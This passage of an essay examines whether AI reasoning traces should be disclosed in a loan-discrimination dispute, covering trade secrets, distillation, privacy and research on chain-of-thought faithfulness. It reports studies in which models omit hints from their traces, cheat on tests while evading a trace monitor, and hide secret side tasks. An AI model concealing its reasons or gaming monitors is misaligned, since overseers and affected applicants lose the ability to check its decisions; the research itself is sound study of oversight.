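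The AI companies describe copying on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 150,000 by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers copying from reasoning traces among the most urgent kinds of distillation, and notes that the abilities of the model trained on the outputs depend partly on how many the copier obtains.

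CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls distillation a strategic vulnerability for the United States and argues that it helps Chinese developers keep up. But distillation's legal status is less clear than words like "attack" suggest. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all treated the copying they detected as a violation of their terms of service, which is a breach of contract. Ruwitch (2026), in *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft*, reports that whether it is also illegal remains a matter of debate. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington can't defend American companies for training on the world's writing while condemning Chinese companies for training on American models' outputs. That is a fair objection to the rhetoric, but it doesn't show that traces lack the commercial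 value that the trade-secret tests require.

### What a lawsuit would release

The applicant's trace would be a single example, compared with a thousand in the smaller *s1* collection, and it would concern a routine loan rather than a hard maths problem. These results give no reason to think a rival could train anything useful on it.

Disclosing a few hundred traces needs more thought, because 817 examples were enough for *LIMO*. But its researchers selected those from tens of millions of problems, while a lender's refusals would mostly be ordinary files on a single subject. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) distinguish the number of queries a copier can make from the number of different prompts it has, and note that good prompts are expensive to produce at scale. A rival that obtained 300 traces from a lawsuit would have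 only 300 prompts, none of which it chose, and the lawsuit would not let it query the model again. Even DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest that Anthropic described, involved 500 times as many exchanges.

Disclosing those 300 traces would put the lender at greater risk than the provider. Every trace would show the same lending policy applied to a different file, so a rival could work out much of the policy by comparing them, even if the court blacked out every direct quotation from it. A rival could also train a small model on the traces to imitate the lender's decisions. The published experiments mostly concern mathematics, coding and web browsing, so they don't show how many loan traces this would take. It could be far fewer than a rival would need to copy the general abilities of the provider's model.

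Disclosing only the relevant passages would probably reduce the risk further. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a model that learned to use websites from full traces completed 41.5% of its tasks. That fell to 33.6% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the training data, and to 31.0% when they cut each block of reasoning off at 500 characters. Passages selected for their relevance to a dispute would differ from these truncated blocks, but the result suggests that fragments make poor training material.

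The provider may worry more about the precedent than about this applicant. If everyone a model rejected could demand the raw trace and publish it, a rival could collect thousands of traces, or submit fake applications to generate more. That risk justifies forbidding recipients to pool traces or train on them, but it is a weak reason to withhold a trace from one applicant who agrees to those terms.

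Providers could instead alter their traces to make them less useful for training, but this can also ruin them as evidence. Allouah and colleagues examined a defence that rewrites traces after the model has produced them. Its developers reported that the accuracy of models trained on the traces fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, but the median length of the rewritten traces they released had dropped from 240 words to two. Another defence changes how the original model generates text, and sometimes fills the trace with repeated nonsense. Libon and colleagues found that deleting the repetition recovered much of the training value. A court would do better to restrict who may use the original traces.

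### Investment and public accountability

The usual defence of trade secrets is that companies invest less when competitors can copy the results for free. Cofone and Strandburg reply that secrecy is justified only if disclosure would prevent a company from recovering its investment. Patents, copyright or being first to market may be enough protection. A government that orders a custom system can pay for the development in the contract, and a system that officials build themselves needs no secrecy to make it profitable.

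They also doubt that secrecy rewards the right investments in decision systems. A buyer often can't tell how good such a system is, even after using it, so a poor one can sell as well as a good one. A lender's best data is often a cheap by-product of its business that no competitor can obtain, so secrecy may protect that data for much longer than the lender's investment justifies.

These replies are stronger against the lender than against the provider. A reasoning model is a general product, and customers can compare it with its rivals on their own tasks. Cofone and Strandburg accept that trade-secret concerns can be justified for commercial products that a decision-maker buys off the shelf, such as the model in the loan case. A provider that sells its model to thousands of businesses has a real interest in keeping large collections of its traces secret, but it is unlikely to invest less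 because one applicant's expert read a few pages.

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Rebecca Wexler argues against the privilege that lets companies withhold trade secrets from evidence in criminal cases. In a passage quoted by Cofone and Strandburg, she says the privilege protects companies more than trade-secret law does, and that encouraging innovation can't justify withholding the evidence completely. A company could answer that compulsory disclosure might stop developers from making software for criminal cases, leaving courts with worse evidence, but a protective order largely addresses that concern.

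The loan applicant doesn't face prison, so not everything Wexler says about criminal defendants applies to her. But the argument against withholding evidence completely still does. If the harm would come from competitors seeing the trace, a court can give it to her expert and keep it from competitors.

Graves and Katyal are especially critical of governments that claim trade secrets. They see a conflict between secrecy for commercial advantage and the openness that people expect of public bodies. They also note that governments use these claims to block disclosure, not to sue anyone who has stolen information. An agency that buys a model may reply that it has promised the provider confidentiality. That promise is a reason to protect the provider's material, but the person whose benefits the agency cut never agreed to it. Graves and Katyal accept that disclosure sometimes causes real commercial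 harm, and they want courts to separate those cases from the rest.

### Leaks

A provider may object that protective orders work only if everyone obeys them. An expert can lose a laptop or later work for a competitor. A court can punish a leak but can't make the information secret again. Leaks are also hard to count because careful leakers leave no evidence.

The harm from a leak depends on how much it would reveal. TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of code would show a competitor how the whole program works, whereas the applicant's trace would show only how a model handled one loan. A ban on sharing or training on a single trace should be enough protection. If a dispute involves a large collection of traces, the provider could reasonably insist on keeping them on a secure computer without internet access, because someone could copy them all in one file.

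### Gaming the decision

Lenders also fear that applicants will learn the rules and manipulate them. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of this only when four conditions are met. The system must use imperfect proxies for what the decision-maker wants to know. The disclosure must concern something that people can change to improve their chances. The change must be worth the effort or expense. And it must improve the person's result without making them more deserving of it.

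By that standard, telling the applicant that her debts were too high carries little risk. If she pays some of them off, she becomes a better borrower, which is what the lender wants. Telling her that her past employment counted against her also carries little risk, because she can't change it. But suppose the trace shows that the model rated people who gave "home repairs" as the purpose of their loan as safer borrowers than people who wrote "other expenses". Anyone could change those words for free, so all four conditions would be met.

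Reasoning models may be easier to game in this way than older scoring formulas, because they read free text and can react to its wording. The lender could fairly ask the court to keep such a passage from the public while letting her expert see it, but if its model depends on a choice of words, secrecy would hide that problem without fixing it. The lender could also check what borrowers spend the money on. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who organised online to game the company's system, and Uber responded by finding some of the loopholes and updating the system.

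### Other people in the trace

The trace may also contain private information about people outside the dispute, such as a guarantor, a former landlord or an ex-husband who shared a debt. This usually raises a privacy issue rather than a trade secret issue. The lender may still object to disclosure on this ground, and the people affected won't be in court to argue for their own privacy.

Models often repeat private information in their traces. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that when models reasoned for longer, their answers became more cautious but their reasoning revealed more. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested four families of models on protected records about third parties. Depending on the model and the test, between 3% and 49% of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the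 answer. These tests were designed to expose failures, so the rates for ordinary loan files could be lower. But one small model, Olmo 3 7B Think, repeated protected records in up to 32% of its replies even when the question had nothing to do with personal data.

Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. Most of them reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a search for the original wording would miss some private details. Someone would have to read each trace before disclosing it, which is easy for one trace but expensive for thousands.

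The privacy objection justifies removing names and identifying details, but the court should be careful about removing more. If the trace shows that the model counted a stranger's unpaid loan among the applicant's debts, that passage may be the best evidence in her case. The court could redact the borrower's identity but leave the amount, so that her expert could rerun the model on her file without that loan.

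### What a valid secret changes

The trade-secret statutes mainly forbid taking or using secrets improperly, such as by theft or breach of confidence. An expert who reads a trace under a court order does neither. The European directive also leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose secrets to courts and authorities in the public interest. In American federal courts, Rule 26(c) lets a judge order that a trade secret "not be revealed or be revealed only in a specified way". The judge can therefore refuse disclosure altogether, but usually has less drastic options. The CJEU likewise requires a case-by-case balance under the GDPR.

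A court should refuse the request on secrecy grounds only when the applicant has little need for the material or no workable restriction would protect it. A judge might well refuse if rerunning her file would answer her question. If she needs the original trace, for example to learn whether the model misread her income, the lender would have to explain how disclosure would still harm it once the court had blacked out its policy.

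The court could appoint an expert to read other applicants' traces on the provider's premises and report only totals, such as how many mention the neighbourhood and how many of those applications were refused. The applicant would get evidence of a pattern without receiving the lender's policy, other people's records or any text that a competitor could train on.

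## Experiments on whether traces state what drove a decision

Suppose the court-appointed expert reads the traces of 1,000 refusals and finds that 34 give the neighbourhood as a reason. The court still needs to know how many of those 34 refusals the neighbourhood caused, and how many of the other 966 it caused without being mentioned. Researchers have studied this kind of question by planting a factor in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it, by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes, and by comparing the trace with measurements of the model's internal activity.

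### Four criteria for a faithful trace

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four criteria. Causal relevance means that every step matters to the answer, which testers can check by replacing a step with its opposite. Causal dependence means that the answer comes from the reasoning. A trace full of correct arithmetic about the applicant's debts would fail this criterion if the model was going to refuse her because of her address and wrote the arithmetic to justify the refusal. Completeness requires the trace to disclose every critical cause. Soundness requires the reasoning to meet the standards of its subject, such as logic or law.

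They call the criteria jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. The relaxed view suits a legal dispute better. If the model refused the applicant because it added up her debts wrongly, she needs a trace that contains the wrong sum. Unsound traces can also accompany correct answers. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model trained only on valid solutions to grade-school maths problems still produced invalid traces for 31.6% of its correct answers to the hardest problems. The paper did not measure whether those traces were faithful.

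Completeness matters most for the applicant. If her debts were one of several reasons for the refusal, a trace that covers only her debts could still meet the other criteria.

Some people object that nobody holds humans to this standard, since a loan officer's stated reasons may also leave out what drove his decision. Barez and colleagues reply that in serious matters we can check people's accounts against documents, while users often rely on traces without any such check. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, to keep its objectives out of the text. Inspecting a model's internal activity raises none of the moral problems of inspecting a person's thoughts. The point about checking is somewhat weaker in a lawsuit, because an expert can compare the trace with the file.

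### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option and check whether the trace mentions the hint. The hint is the only change to the prompt, so it is the likely cause of the switch.

In an early test of this kind, published in 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in their prompts so that the correct one always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and justified whatever answer they had picked.

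Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt told them to. Chen and colleagues (2025) used six types of hint to test two models that had been trained to reason. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that the traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete.

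Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six types of hint, in 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The best result is far above the 2025 figures, but it may be weak evidence about the lender's model. Developers have released newer models since, and outside researchers can't run the test on a closed model if its provider withholds the raw trace.

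A provider also couldn't settle the matter by quoting its model's score, because the score depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's study but 59% in another that Barez and colleagues cite. When Young graded the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the result also depends on where a preference cue appears in the prompt and how it arrives. Young cites one experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

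One of Young's findings supports asking for the trace rather than relying on the model's final answer. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. Young suggests that models suppress the mention in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and repeat little of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the answer misses most of the mentions.

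A hint test covers only the factor the researchers planted. A high score doesn't show that the other steps in the trace mattered, or that the trace included every other cause. A planted hint is also easier to notice than an applicant's address, which is an ordinary part of a loan file and may influence the decision through several other facts.

### How much a mention proves

The hint results allow an estimate of how many of the expert's 34 mentions are true. The estimate assumes that a forbidden factor, the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, drove 100 of the 1,000 refusals, meaning that the model would have approved those applicants without it. It also assumes that the trace gives this factor as a reason in 25% of those 100 refusals, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate for hints, and in 1% of the other 900. The expert would then find 25 true mentions and 9 false ones.

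Write D for "the factor drove this refusal" and M for "the trace mentions it as a reason". Bayes' rule gives

$P(D \mid M) = \dfrac{0.25 \times 0.10}{0.25 \times 0.10 + 0.01 \times 0.90} = \dfrac{25}{34} \approx 74\%$

The other 966 traces don't mention the neighbourhood, and 75 of them belong to refusals that it drove. When a trace doesn't mention it, the probability that it drove the refusal therefore falls only from 10% to about 7.8%. On these assumptions, an omission is weak evidence that the neighbourhood didn't drive the refusal, although a mention is strong evidence that it did.

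| How often the trace mentions a factor that drove the refusal | Model with that rate in hint tests | Probability after a mention | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 7.8% |
| 39% | DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 6.4% |
| 89.9% | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 91% | 1.1% |

At a rate of 39%, a trace that mentions a factor is somewhat stronger evidence that the factor influenced the decision, but leaving it out is still weak evidence that it didn't. An omission starts to help the lender only near the top of Young's range, and only if the rate for planted hints also holds for loan files.

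The result is more sensitive to the rate of false mentions, which the hint tests don't measure because they count only cases in which the hint changed the answer. If the trace named the neighbourhood in 5% of the unaffected refusals instead of 1%, a mention would raise the probability to only 36%. At 20%, it would be 12%, barely above the starting point. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that false mentions can happen when a model brings up a hint while checking its answer, even though the hint had no influence. A loan trace may likewise repeat the address only because it is in the file. The expert should therefore count only passages that treat the neighbourhood as a reason to refuse.

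### Editing or replacing the trace

Hint tests don't show whether the trace itself affected the answer, so researchers also test what happens when they change the trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* used 50 questions to which three open models almost always gave one particular item. For example, when asked to "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", they almost always included Einstein. The researchers then started the trace with a reason to leave that item out. For Einstein, one version gave a wild reason, hatred of humans, and the other a plausible one, that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The share of answers with the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason.

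The researchers then asked the models 30,000 times why the item was missing. The models gave the real cause in 1.0% to 17.9% of replies after the wild reason, and in 14.2% to 70.9% after the plausible one. Otherwise, they typically made up an unrelated explanation, such as that Einstein overshadowed other scientists. If the lender asks its model afterwards why it refused the applicant, the reply could therefore be much worse evidence than the original trace.

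Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, replaced several models' entire traces with a single trace from elsewhere, after another model had removed any stated answer. On a set of medical calculations, this raised agreement among the models from 25% to 66%, and they often agreed on a wrong answer. The traces clearly influenced the models' answers and could raise or lower their accuracy. On average, the models got 29% of the calculations right with an empty trace, 37% to 39% with a trace from one of the three strongest models, and 23% or 24% with a trace from one of the two weakest.

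Both experiments establish that text in a trace can change an answer, but not that a particular sentence changed the answer in the applicant's case. An expert could delete "the neighbourhood is risky" from her trace and rerun the model from that point, but either result would be open to challenge. If the model still refused her, the remark may have had no effect, or the model may have reached the same decision another way. Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model still answered 12 after testers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its working for √144. If the decision changed, the cause might be that the edited trace no longer resembled anything the model would write, which can make its behaviour unpredictable.

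### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful, since no readable account can cover everything a model computes in parallel. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of traces counted as unfaithful. They then replaced each of those traces with three dots to see whether the answer changed. The answer changed for more than 20% of the traces in many of their tests, and for 60% in one, so those traces had affected the answer even though they omitted the hint.

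They also generated 128 traces per question to see whether any would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model, gemma-3-4b, had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or consisted of black squares marking an answer, more attempts made almost no difference.

These results limit what an expert can learn by rerunning the applicant's file and reading several traces. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that a particular factor drove the refusal. If each trace independently had a 25% chance of mentioning a factor that drove the refusal, eight traces that don't mention it would lower that probability to about 1%. But if the model almost never mentions that kind of factor, the expert learns little more from eight such traces than from one.

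Another of their experiments shows how a factor can work through a trace that never mentions it. In terms of the loan, let $x$ be the applicant's file and $x'$ the same file with a different address. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the traces the model writes for each, and $p(x, z)$ the probability that it refuses when given file $x$ and trace $z$. Averaged over many traces, the effect of the address divides into

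$\text{direct effect} = p(x, z') - p(x', z')$

$\text{effect through the trace} = p(x', z) - p(x', z')$

Zaman and Srivastava measured both for hints that the trace didn't mention. When the hint was the professor's opinion, they found an effect through the trace for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Similarly, the applicant's address might lead the model to call her job history "unstable" instead of "varied", and that word might lead it to refuse her. Every sentence in the trace would then have contributed to the refusal without mentioning her address.

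Their evidence has weaknesses. Only one of the five models they tested, Qwen3-32B, was a reasoning model. Only 36% of the mentions their automated judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. But their conclusions held when they reran two of the tests on traces that contained no words from the hint. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

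If the applicant's address drove the refusal and the trace omits it, she loses the same evidence whether researchers call the trace incomplete or unfaithful. The distinction matters more for the factors the trace does mention. An incomplete trace can still be a good guide to those factors, so a court needn't dismiss a remark about her neighbourhood just because the trace leaves other things out.

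### Comparing the trace with internal measurements

Researchers who have a model's weights can compare the trace with the internal activity that produced it. In one case that Barez and colleagues describe, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The trace looked like an ordinary calculation, with an intermediate value of 0.8 that led to 4. Measurements of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from 4, producing 0.8 because that value would lead to the hinted answer.

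Such measurements can also detect an influence that the text omits. Zaman and Srivastava decoded the intermediate activity of models whose traces contained no words from the hint, and still found words related to it, often at the start of a numbered step or around a word such as "however". This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the hint was shaping the reasoning, so they also ran the experiment that separates direct effects from effects through the trace.

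A court couldn't yet rely on these methods for a loan decision. According to Barez and colleagues, the detailed methods are hard to scale to large models, while those that need less computation give coarse or only correlational results. Changing a model's internal activity to test a cause can have unintended effects. Most methods also examine one token at a time, while a reason for refusing a loan takes at least a phrase. If the model is closed, only the provider has the weights, so the applicant's expert would need the provider's cooperation or a court order.

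### How well people read traces

A judge can misread even a faithful trace. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested 80 people with university degrees on traces that two open models had written for easy maths problems. The researchers removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. Participants then picked which of four sentences had changed the later one when removed. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and spending longer on a question didn't help. Nobody scored above 48%. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct only about 40% of the time.

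That task is probably harder than the one a court would face. A judge needs to know whether one factor changed one decision, which doesn't require tracing how each sentence led to the next. In one question, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing it changed the model's next remark, but the researchers didn't test whether it also changed the final answer.

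Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested a task closer to a judge's. They showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer an altered version. When participants tried again with GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. In other cases, a plausible but irrelevant detail in the explanation led a participant to abandon a correct prediction.

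The study was small, and GPT-4 isn't a reasoning model. Still, the gap between confidence and accuracy is worrying, because a judge who reads a fluent trace could become much surer of why a model refused without becoming much better at identifying the cause. Clear writing doesn't prevent this. Pal and colleagues had 15 computer science and healthcare researchers rate traces for clarity and ease of following. The researchers tended to prefer traces that led models to agree with one another, although the models could agree on wrong answers. This study didn't test whether readers could tell what had driven the answer.

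### True reasons that don't help

An applicant may care less about why the model refused her than about what would get her approved. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested whether explanations help with this, using 20 language models and seven sets of rules for matters such as public housing and student aid. The rules determined each decision and the models only explained it, so Arunkumar could calculate exactly what would change the outcome.

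In one example, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify them. Gemma-4-12B's explanation mentioned only the assets. The explanation was true, but if the family had reduced their assets and reapplied, the rules would have excluded them again because of the home. In six of the seven sets of rules, when a refusal had several reasons, fixing only one of them almost never reversed the refusal.

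The strongest models usually cited enough reasons that changing the facts they cited could reverse the decision. This was true in 92% to 99% of their refusals with several reasons, compared with 23% to 70% for small open models. But specific advice was often wrong. Arunkumar tested this advice by making only the changes that each explanation recommended and running the rules again. When 13 of the models wrote to the person directly, their advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

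The loan applicant's notice may have the same fault. She could pay off her debts and then be refused again because of her neighbourhood. The raw trace might contain reasons the notice left out, which would make it useful to her even if she never alleged discrimination. But Arunkumar didn't examine traces, so this advantage is untested.

Explanations might also be worse for some groups than for others. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each scenario stated the decision, and the model had to explain it to two people who differed only in a demographic signal, such as their name. Veldanda reports significant differences on all eight measures, including length, tone and hedging. But that analysis tested only whether the two explanations differed at all, as almost any two texts would, and not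 which group got the better one.

The comparisons that tracked the direction of differences found much less. Explanations about Muslim applicants gave about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those about Christian applicants, but this comparison used only 40 pairs. Explanations about women were about 17 words longer than those about men. Explanations about racial minorities were about two words shorter than those about White people, which could easily be chance. No human readers rated the explanations, and Veldanda removed any reasoning text before measuring the explanations. The results give auditors a reason to compare explanations across groups, but a short trace isn't evidence that race counted against a particular applicant.

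### Rerunning the decision

Rerunning the applicant's file with a different address tests whether the address affects the model's decision, regardless of what the model wrote. The expert needs the same model version, lending instructions and settings, and must also change any neighbourhood statistics that the lender added because of the address. The expert can also try a third version with an address in a demographically similar neighbourhood, to see how much the decision changes with any change of address. To separate the effect of race from that of, say, local default rates, the expert can change only the demographic figures.

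Rerunning the model with only the applicant's stated race changed is a better test than reading the trace for most questions about discrimination. It can detect a factor that the trace omits, and it doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation. It can still understate discrimination if other facts in the file, such as the applicant's name or former employer, also signal her race. It also tests only the factors that somebody suspects. If the model misread her income, the trace might be the only thing that would prompt an expert to check.

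A rerun can narrow the possibilities for what happened in the original decision, but it can't establish which one occurred. In the earlier example, the model refuses her file 92% of the time with her own address and 62% of the time with the other one. The address therefore made the difference in at least 30 of every 100 runs with her own address, and in at most 38, because the model approves the altered file only 38% of the time. Since 92 of those 100 runs end in refusal, the chance that her address was decisive in her own refusal is between 30/92 and 38/92, or about 33% to 41%.

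Assuming the same rates as before, 25% for true mentions and 1% for false ones, an original trace that gives the neighbourhood as a reason would raise that estimate to between 92% and 95%. One that does not would lower it to between 27% and 35%. The rerun alone would not be enough to show that the address was more likely than not decisive, but the rerun combined with a mention in the original trace would be more than enough.

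## Evidence on whether disclosure makes traces less faithful

Disclosure can't change the applicant's own trace, because the model wrote it before she complained. But if courts let people like her read traces, providers and lenders would have a reason to change what their models write, and the next applicant might find nothing useful in hers.

In the earlier example of 1,000 refusals, traces mentioned a forbidden factor in 25% of the refusals it drove, and 25 of the 34 mentions the expert found were true. If disclosure cut that 25% to 5% and changed nothing else, the expert would find 14 mentions, of which five would be true. The chance that a mentioned factor drove the refusal would fall from 74% to 36%.

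### The argument for keeping traces private

The concern that disclosure would bring training pressure comes from Korbak and colleagues, who raised it when considering whether developers should show traces to users so that users could report problems. They recommended neither showing nor hiding traces, so they warn about disclosure without arguing against it.

A provider could use the warning to defend secrecy, arguing that as long as no outsider sees the raw traces, it can leave them as they are, including the parts that would look terrible in court. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on traces because it reads them to catch misbehaviour. That policy weakens the case for secrecy a little, because a provider that supervises its models by reading their traces would damage its own safety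 system if it trained the traces to look good, whether or not a court could see them.

The argument assumes that disclosure would lead companies to put pressure on traces, and that this pressure would make them less informative. Nearly all the evidence is about the effect of pressure on traces. How companies would respond to court orders is mostly guesswork.

### Training traces to look acceptable

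The simplest response for a provider worried about disclosure is to penalise the model during training whenever a trace contains something awkward. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied this kind of training in 2025. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that a model trained against a monitor of its traces can keep misbehaving while the misbehaviour becomes harder to read. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced the effect on open models, after earlier demonstrations on closed company systems.

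Anwar and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on short programming tasks, rewarding it for passing tests it could see and for getting past a monitor that read its traces. They then picked a version of the model in which the problem was severe. In 86.3% of its attempts, this version cheated by writing a program that passed the visible tests without solving the task. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating attempts and 2.9% of the others.

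The equivalent in lending would be a model that still refuses people because of their neighbourhood but mentions only their debts in its trace. A court would be worse off with such a trace than with none, because the trace would seem to clear the lender. But the researchers rewarded the model for evading the monitor and deliberately chose a bad version. The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but it gives little idea of how far a provider worried about disclosure would go, or how much less faithful a milder penalty would make the traces.

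In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on rewritten versions of its own traces from 15,000 maths problems it had solved correctly. Another model had rewritten each trace in the voice of a character without changing the answer. None of the examples involved concealment, and a provider might do such training with no intention of hiding anything.

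They then gave the model a main task and a secret side task, and had a monitor look for signs of the side task in the trace. Their score was

$\text{g-mean}^2 = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{side task completed}) \times P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{no side task})$

The monitor's score fell from 0.94 before the training to 0.68 afterwards. If the monitor correctly cleared 95% of the ordinary runs both times, it went from catching about 99% of the side tasks to about 72%.

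A provider that trained its traces to sound neutral and professional, in case a judge read them, would be doing something fairly similar. The model's traces also became shorter, but the gap remained when the researchers compared traces of the same length. They don't know why a change of voice has this effect. On physics side tasks, the model scored 0.07 lower than the original when it needed written reasoning to do the task, and 0.16 lower when it didn't. A loan decision probably doesn't need written reasoning, so the 0.16 drop is more relevant to the applicant's case.

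### Accidental training at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies have also rewarded models for their traces by mistake. During reinforcement learning, a grader, often another language model, scores each of the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can see the trace, the trace can affect the score.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three such cases. A technical error exposed traces to the reward system in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already affected a much smaller number of episodes for Opus 4.6. Traces had also influenced the training of Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

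OpenAI found similar mistakes in its own training with a new automated check. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader that could see traces scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found no easily measured difference between the scores that graders gave with and without the traces. Its measurements of monitorability also stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI reran the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on the score. It also ran experiments that deliberately applied pressure to traces, most of which affected more samples than the accidents had, and the properties it measured didn't change.

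These results are reassuring about small amounts of pressure on commercial models. The reviewer at Redwood thought they removed about 80% of the concern that the accidents had raised. But training could still have removed something rare. If a model mentioned a bad goal in one trace in a thousand, and the grader marked down only those traces, the model could learn to stop mentioning it while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. Remarks about neighbourhoods could disappear in the same way, and an average over many kinds of task would barely change, even if those remarks were the only part of the trace that an applicant could use.

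OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) shows how hard such changes are to measure. Monitors that read traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers. Overall monitorability was slightly better than for GPT-5.2 Thinking and somewhat worse than for GPT-5 Thinking, but two groups of tests got much worse. After reading samples, OpenAI's staff attributed much of the decline to faulty grading. In one group, the traces referred to a planted hint and seemed to use it, but the grader didn't consider the final answer biased, so the monitor's correct observation counted as a false alarm. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had overstated its use of the hint. It plans to leave both groups out of future system cards until it has fixed them.

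That explanation is plausible. Guan and colleagues attributed another apparent decline, in a test of whether models deliberately give wrong answers, to random noise. But a provider that judges which of its own bad results are real isn't an ideal witness on the quality of its traces. The applicant's expert could ask the provider whether any grader saw the model's traces during training and, if so, what the grader rewarded.

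### Training on answers and summaries

A provider can avoid grading traces and still change them. With the prompt x, the trace z and the answer y as before, suppose a grader that reads only the answer gives it a score R(y). A standard form of reinforcement learning adjusts the weights θ in the direction

$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(z \mid x) + R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big]$

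The score multiplies the term for the trace as well as the term for the answer. If the grader marks down answers that mention a neighbourhood, and traces that mention neighbourhoods tend to lead to such answers, training makes those traces less probable, but the model may still use the address.

Korbak and colleagues describe other ways this can happen. The same weights often produce both the trace and the answer, so habits the model learns for answers can carry over to its traces. If human raters see the traces, the traces may affect how they rate the answers, and developers then build those preferences into their graders.

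Some experiments support this. Yong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Drori and colleagues as evidence that supervising only a model's outputs can obscure its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hadida and colleagues, in which the effect carried over to tasks outside the training. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that this kind of spillover affected OpenAI's traces more than the accidental grading did.

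Traces face this pressure even if no court ever sees them. No provider wants its model to give a customer an answer that cites somebody's race, and lenders must already send applicants reasons that will survive legal scrutiny. Companies therefore already have strong reason to train answers to look acceptable, and the effect of disclosure would be only the pressure it added.

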